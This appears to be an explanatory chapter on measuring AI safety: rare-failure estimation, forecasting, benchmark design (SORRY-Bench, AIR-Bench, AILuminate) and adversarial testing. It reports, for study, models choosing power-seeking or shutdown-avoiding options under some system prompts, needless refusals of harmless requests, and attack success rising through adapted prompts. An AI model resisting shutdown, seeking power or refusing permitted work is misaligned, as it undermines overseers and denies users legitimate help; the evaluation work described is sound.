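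Sampling 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it fails more often, sample answers from the copy, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. An answer that the copy gives 1,000 times as often as the original therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate a failure rate of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It requires access to the model's parameters, which outside evaluators of commercial models seldom have.

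The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 neutral ways each, and the chance of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude with the wording. Ten thousand harmless answers to one wording are weak evidence about another, so an evaluator who wants to know how a model handles a topic has to sample wordings too.

### Forecasting rare failures from the worst queries

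The rule of three uses only the number of failures, which is zero in a clean test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same queries by estimating each one's probability of producing the failure. A query with a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing it will usually look safe in a test, but it is more worrying than one with a 1 in a billion chance.

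They look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. For each query with probability *p*, they calculate a score *ψ* = −log(−log *p*). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

log(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*

Here 1/*n* is the share of queries that score at least *ψ*. The line implies that −log *p* shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the invented example below, the evaluator observes the first two rows in a test of 1,000 queries and extends the pattern to estimate the rest.

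| Number of queries | −log<sub>10</sub> *p* | Highest probability expected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives the reason to expect a straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the highest values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one that produces this line.

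The test of the method used 100,000 model-written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Forecasts from subsets of 100 to 1,000 queries were compared with results for much larger sets. The baseline in the table fits a standard bell-shaped curve to all the scores, while the method fits a line to the highest ten. An error of 10 means that forecasts were typically ten times too high or too low.

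| Forecast | Error with the tail method | Error with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure overall | 20 | 320 |

The forecasts in the first row were more useful than their typical error of 50 suggests, because 72% were within a factor of ten. A minority of very bad misses must account for much of that error. The tail method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. An underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

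Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other wordings of the same information. In a smaller test that sampled complete answers, forecasts of the highest probability were off by 17 percentage points on average. Jones and colleagues also forecast whether any of a large number of system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, would make it choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was 5 points, but it rose to 14 on questions where no prompt in the small set had made the bad option the more likely choice, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

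None of the forecasts covered more than a thousandfold increase in queries. All of them assumed that later queries would resemble the earlier ones, but people who want to misuse a model may try a different approach when one fails. The line is also fitted to ten points, so a different small set can give a different forecast. An alarming forecast is still a good reason to investigate, but these limits make a reassuring one much weaker evidence of safety.

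Angell and colleagues later used their probability estimates to forecast the worst results on unseen queries, and the forecasts were accurate. The test was fairly easy, though, because they split 7,725 reworded requests at random, with 30% for fitting and 70% for checking. Nearly every original request therefore had versions in both sets, and the checking set was little more than twice the size of the fitting set.

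### Three ways to balance hazards

A safety benchmark needs to cover different categories of hazard as well as have enough items. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) mapped ten earlier datasets onto one list of 44 categories and found the coverage very uneven. Fraud, for example, had about three times as many items as self-harm. They built a new set with ten requests in each category.

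*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) took its categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. For the *AILuminate* benchmark (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a working group at MLCommons, an industry nonprofit, agreed on 12 hazards.

| | SORRY-Bench | AIR-Bench 2024 | AILuminate Safety v1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 44 | 314 | 12 |
| Items | 440 | 5,694 | 12,000 for practice, 12,000 hidden |
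| Items per category | 10 | About 18 on average | 1,000 in each set |
| Main score | Share of unsafe requests fulfilled | Share of risky requests refused | Share of answers that violate the rules, converted to a grade |

Ten items per category are enough to give each category equal weight in an average, but too few to judge any single category. If a model refuses all ten requests about fraud, its true rate of compliance could still be as high as 26%. The worst category is also hard to identify. If a model's true rate of compliance is 10% in all 44 categories, at least one category will show a rate of 30% or more by chance in 96% of such tests. Evaluators who want to report the worst category should therefore measure it again with new items.

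SORRY-Bench adds 8,800 items by rewriting its 440 requests in 20 ways, each changing the style, language or format. The added items show how much wording affects compliance, but they cover no new topics. Some models complied less often in languages such as Tamil because they struggled to understand the request, but the score wrongly counts this as refusal.

Zeng and colleagues used regulations and policies as something close to a sampling frame for categories, which let them find gaps in other benchmarks. The most complete of three earlier benchmarks covered 71% of the 45 broader categories. None of the three covered automated decisions, such as whether someone should get a loan, although rules in the EU, the US and China all mention them.

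A hazard can also gain weight because lawmakers described it in detail. Hate speech, for example, has separate subcategories for age, gender, occupation and genetic information, among others. Language models wrote five to ten base prompts per category, with human editing, and the team then added two kinds of rewording, so the items form groups of related prompts. If every base prompt got both rewordings, the 5,694 items come from 1,898 base prompts, or about six per category.

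AILuminate has far fewer categories but enough items to measure each one. Its practice and hidden sets are random draws from the same pool, so if a developer trains a system on the practice prompts, its scores on the two sets should differ. For a system with a 2% violation rate, chance alone would produce a gap of up to about 0.35 percentage points if the prompts were independent. Ghosh and colleagues report that only a tenth of the practice prompts are public and the rest are available on request, but MLCommons describes all 12,000 as public.

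MLCommons added French prompts to AILuminate in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). The AILuminate family now also covers Chinese and includes a separate draft test of resistance to attacks. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* gives totals of 59,624 prompts and 109 models tested.

AILuminate grades range from "Poor" to "Excellent". Most grades depend on how a system compares with a reference based on two of the safest small open models. If the reference violates the rules on 2% of prompts, a system that violates them on between 1% and 3% is "Good". The reference will probably improve over time, so an unchanged system could get a lower grade later.

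"Excellent" instead requires a violation rate of no more than 0.1%, or 12 violations in 12,000 prompts. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1% would require six or fewer. The 1,000 prompts for a single hazard are too few to show this, since even with no violations the true rate could be as high as 0.3%. Ghosh and colleagues also designed the automatic judge to miss few violations, even though this meant many false alarms. If it wrongly flags more than one safe answer in 1,000, even a perfectly safe system will usually fall short of "Excellent".

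*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the builders of AILuminate's predecessor identified many ways it could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on these problems for the new version.

### What an average over hazards means

Ghosh and colleagues distinguish a hazard, a possible source of harm, from risk, which combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. A score that weights all hazards equally doesn't account for probability or severity. The next table uses invented figures for two systems and gives severity relative to one case of bad advice.

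| Hazard | Requests per million | Severity | System A's failure rate | System B's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified advice | 1,000 | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| Fraud | 100 | 10 | 2% | 2% |
| Weapons | 1 | 10,000 | 0.3% | 3% |
| **Equal average** | | | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| **Failures per million requests** | | | 102 | 12 |
| **Failures weighted by severity** | | | 150 | 330 |

System B has the better average and far fewer failures, but more than twice the expected harm. The harm comparison depends on the severity of a weapons failure, which nobody can measure precisely. If that severity were 1,000 instead of 10,000, B would be the safer system. The two systems have equal expected harm at a severity of about 3,300, so an evaluator can at least ask experts whether the true figure is likely to be higher or lower.

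Truong and colleagues proved that a total score can capture all the information in the results about a system's ability only if a single underlying trait drives every result. Refusals don't fit that condition well. On SORRY-Bench, Gemini-1.5-Flash refused every request for legal advice, which most of the other 55 models usually provided. Model makers set different policies on such topics, so the average score partly reflects disagreement about what counts as unsafe. If the benchmark reports results by category, a company that considers legal advice acceptable can leave that category out.

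### Why a safety test needs harmless requests

A program that refuses every request would get a perfect score on both SORRY-Bench and AIR-Bench. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that refusing everything may not be ideal. To detect needless refusals, a test must include requests that a system should answer. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combines five benchmarks, one of which, XSTest, includes harmless requests that superficially resemble dangerous ones.

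If a test mixes harmful and harmless requests and reports the share of correct responses, the mix can decide which system scores higher. For example, a cautious system that refuses 98% of harmful requests but also 30% of harmless ones would outscore a more balanced system that refuses 90% and 3% only if harmful requests made up a large enough share of the test.

| Harmful share of the test | Cautious system | Balanced system |
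|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95.2% | 90.7% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 93.5% |
| 10% | 72.8% | 96.3% |

The ranking changes when harmful requests make up about 77% of the test. Reporting the two refusal rates separately avoids this problem and lets readers apply their own weights.

The choice of harmless requests also matters. Suppose a system refuses 20% of harmless requests that look dangerous and 0.1% of the rest. If the dangerous-looking ones make up 1% of harmless use, the system refuses about 0.3% of harmless requests overall. A set made only of dangerous-looking requests would give a refusal rate of 20%, nearly 70 times as high. That set is still better for a developer who wants to reduce these refusals.

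Some requests are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 unpublished chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Its developers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern in about 30 models. A test containing only clear-cut requests could not have shown this.

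### Ordinary use and deliberate attacks

Contractors wrote all of AILuminate's standard prompts to elicit hazardous answers, so the prompts are not a sample of ordinary use. Ghosh and colleagues thought it almost impossible to use prompts from real, unknowing users, mainly because of privacy. To estimate how often violations happen in ordinary use, a developer would have to multiply the violation rate by the share of hazardous requests in its own logs. If a system violates the rules on 1% of hazardous requests, and one request in 1,000 is hazardous, it violates them once in 100,000 requests. This calculation assumes that the contractors' prompts are about as difficult as real users' hazardous requests.

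Models get much worse safety results under deliberate attack. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models were "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate's standard test, but that safety declined in every model tested with adversarial prompts. The size of the decline depends partly on how hard the attacker tries. In a pilot study for AILuminate, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% by adapting them in fewer than five steps. Even without adapting, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, recommends that evaluators fix the number of attempts in advance and report it.

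The makeup of an adversarial set reflects the people who wrote it. According to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* (2026), volunteers submitted more than 42,000 attacks, and the organisers kept 4,216. Swahili accounts for 33.4% of the tests and Amharic for 3.3%, a difference that reflects who took part more than where models fail most. If the organisers kept mainly attacks that worked on one model, the set would also make that model look worse than others. The set can still reveal failures that an English test would miss.

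A random sample of ordinary use can estimate how often current users encounter a failure, but it may miss rare failures, while a successful attack proves that a failure is possible without showing how common it is. The insurer can combine the two methods. Suppose a deliberate search finds that its assistant leaks medical details when a file contains letters from two customers. The insurer finds 80 such files among last year's 40,000 claims, runs the assistant on all of them and sees four leaks. This gives the number of leaks from this cause in a year's claims, but doesn't count leaks from other causes. A random sample of 200 claims would probably have found none of the four.
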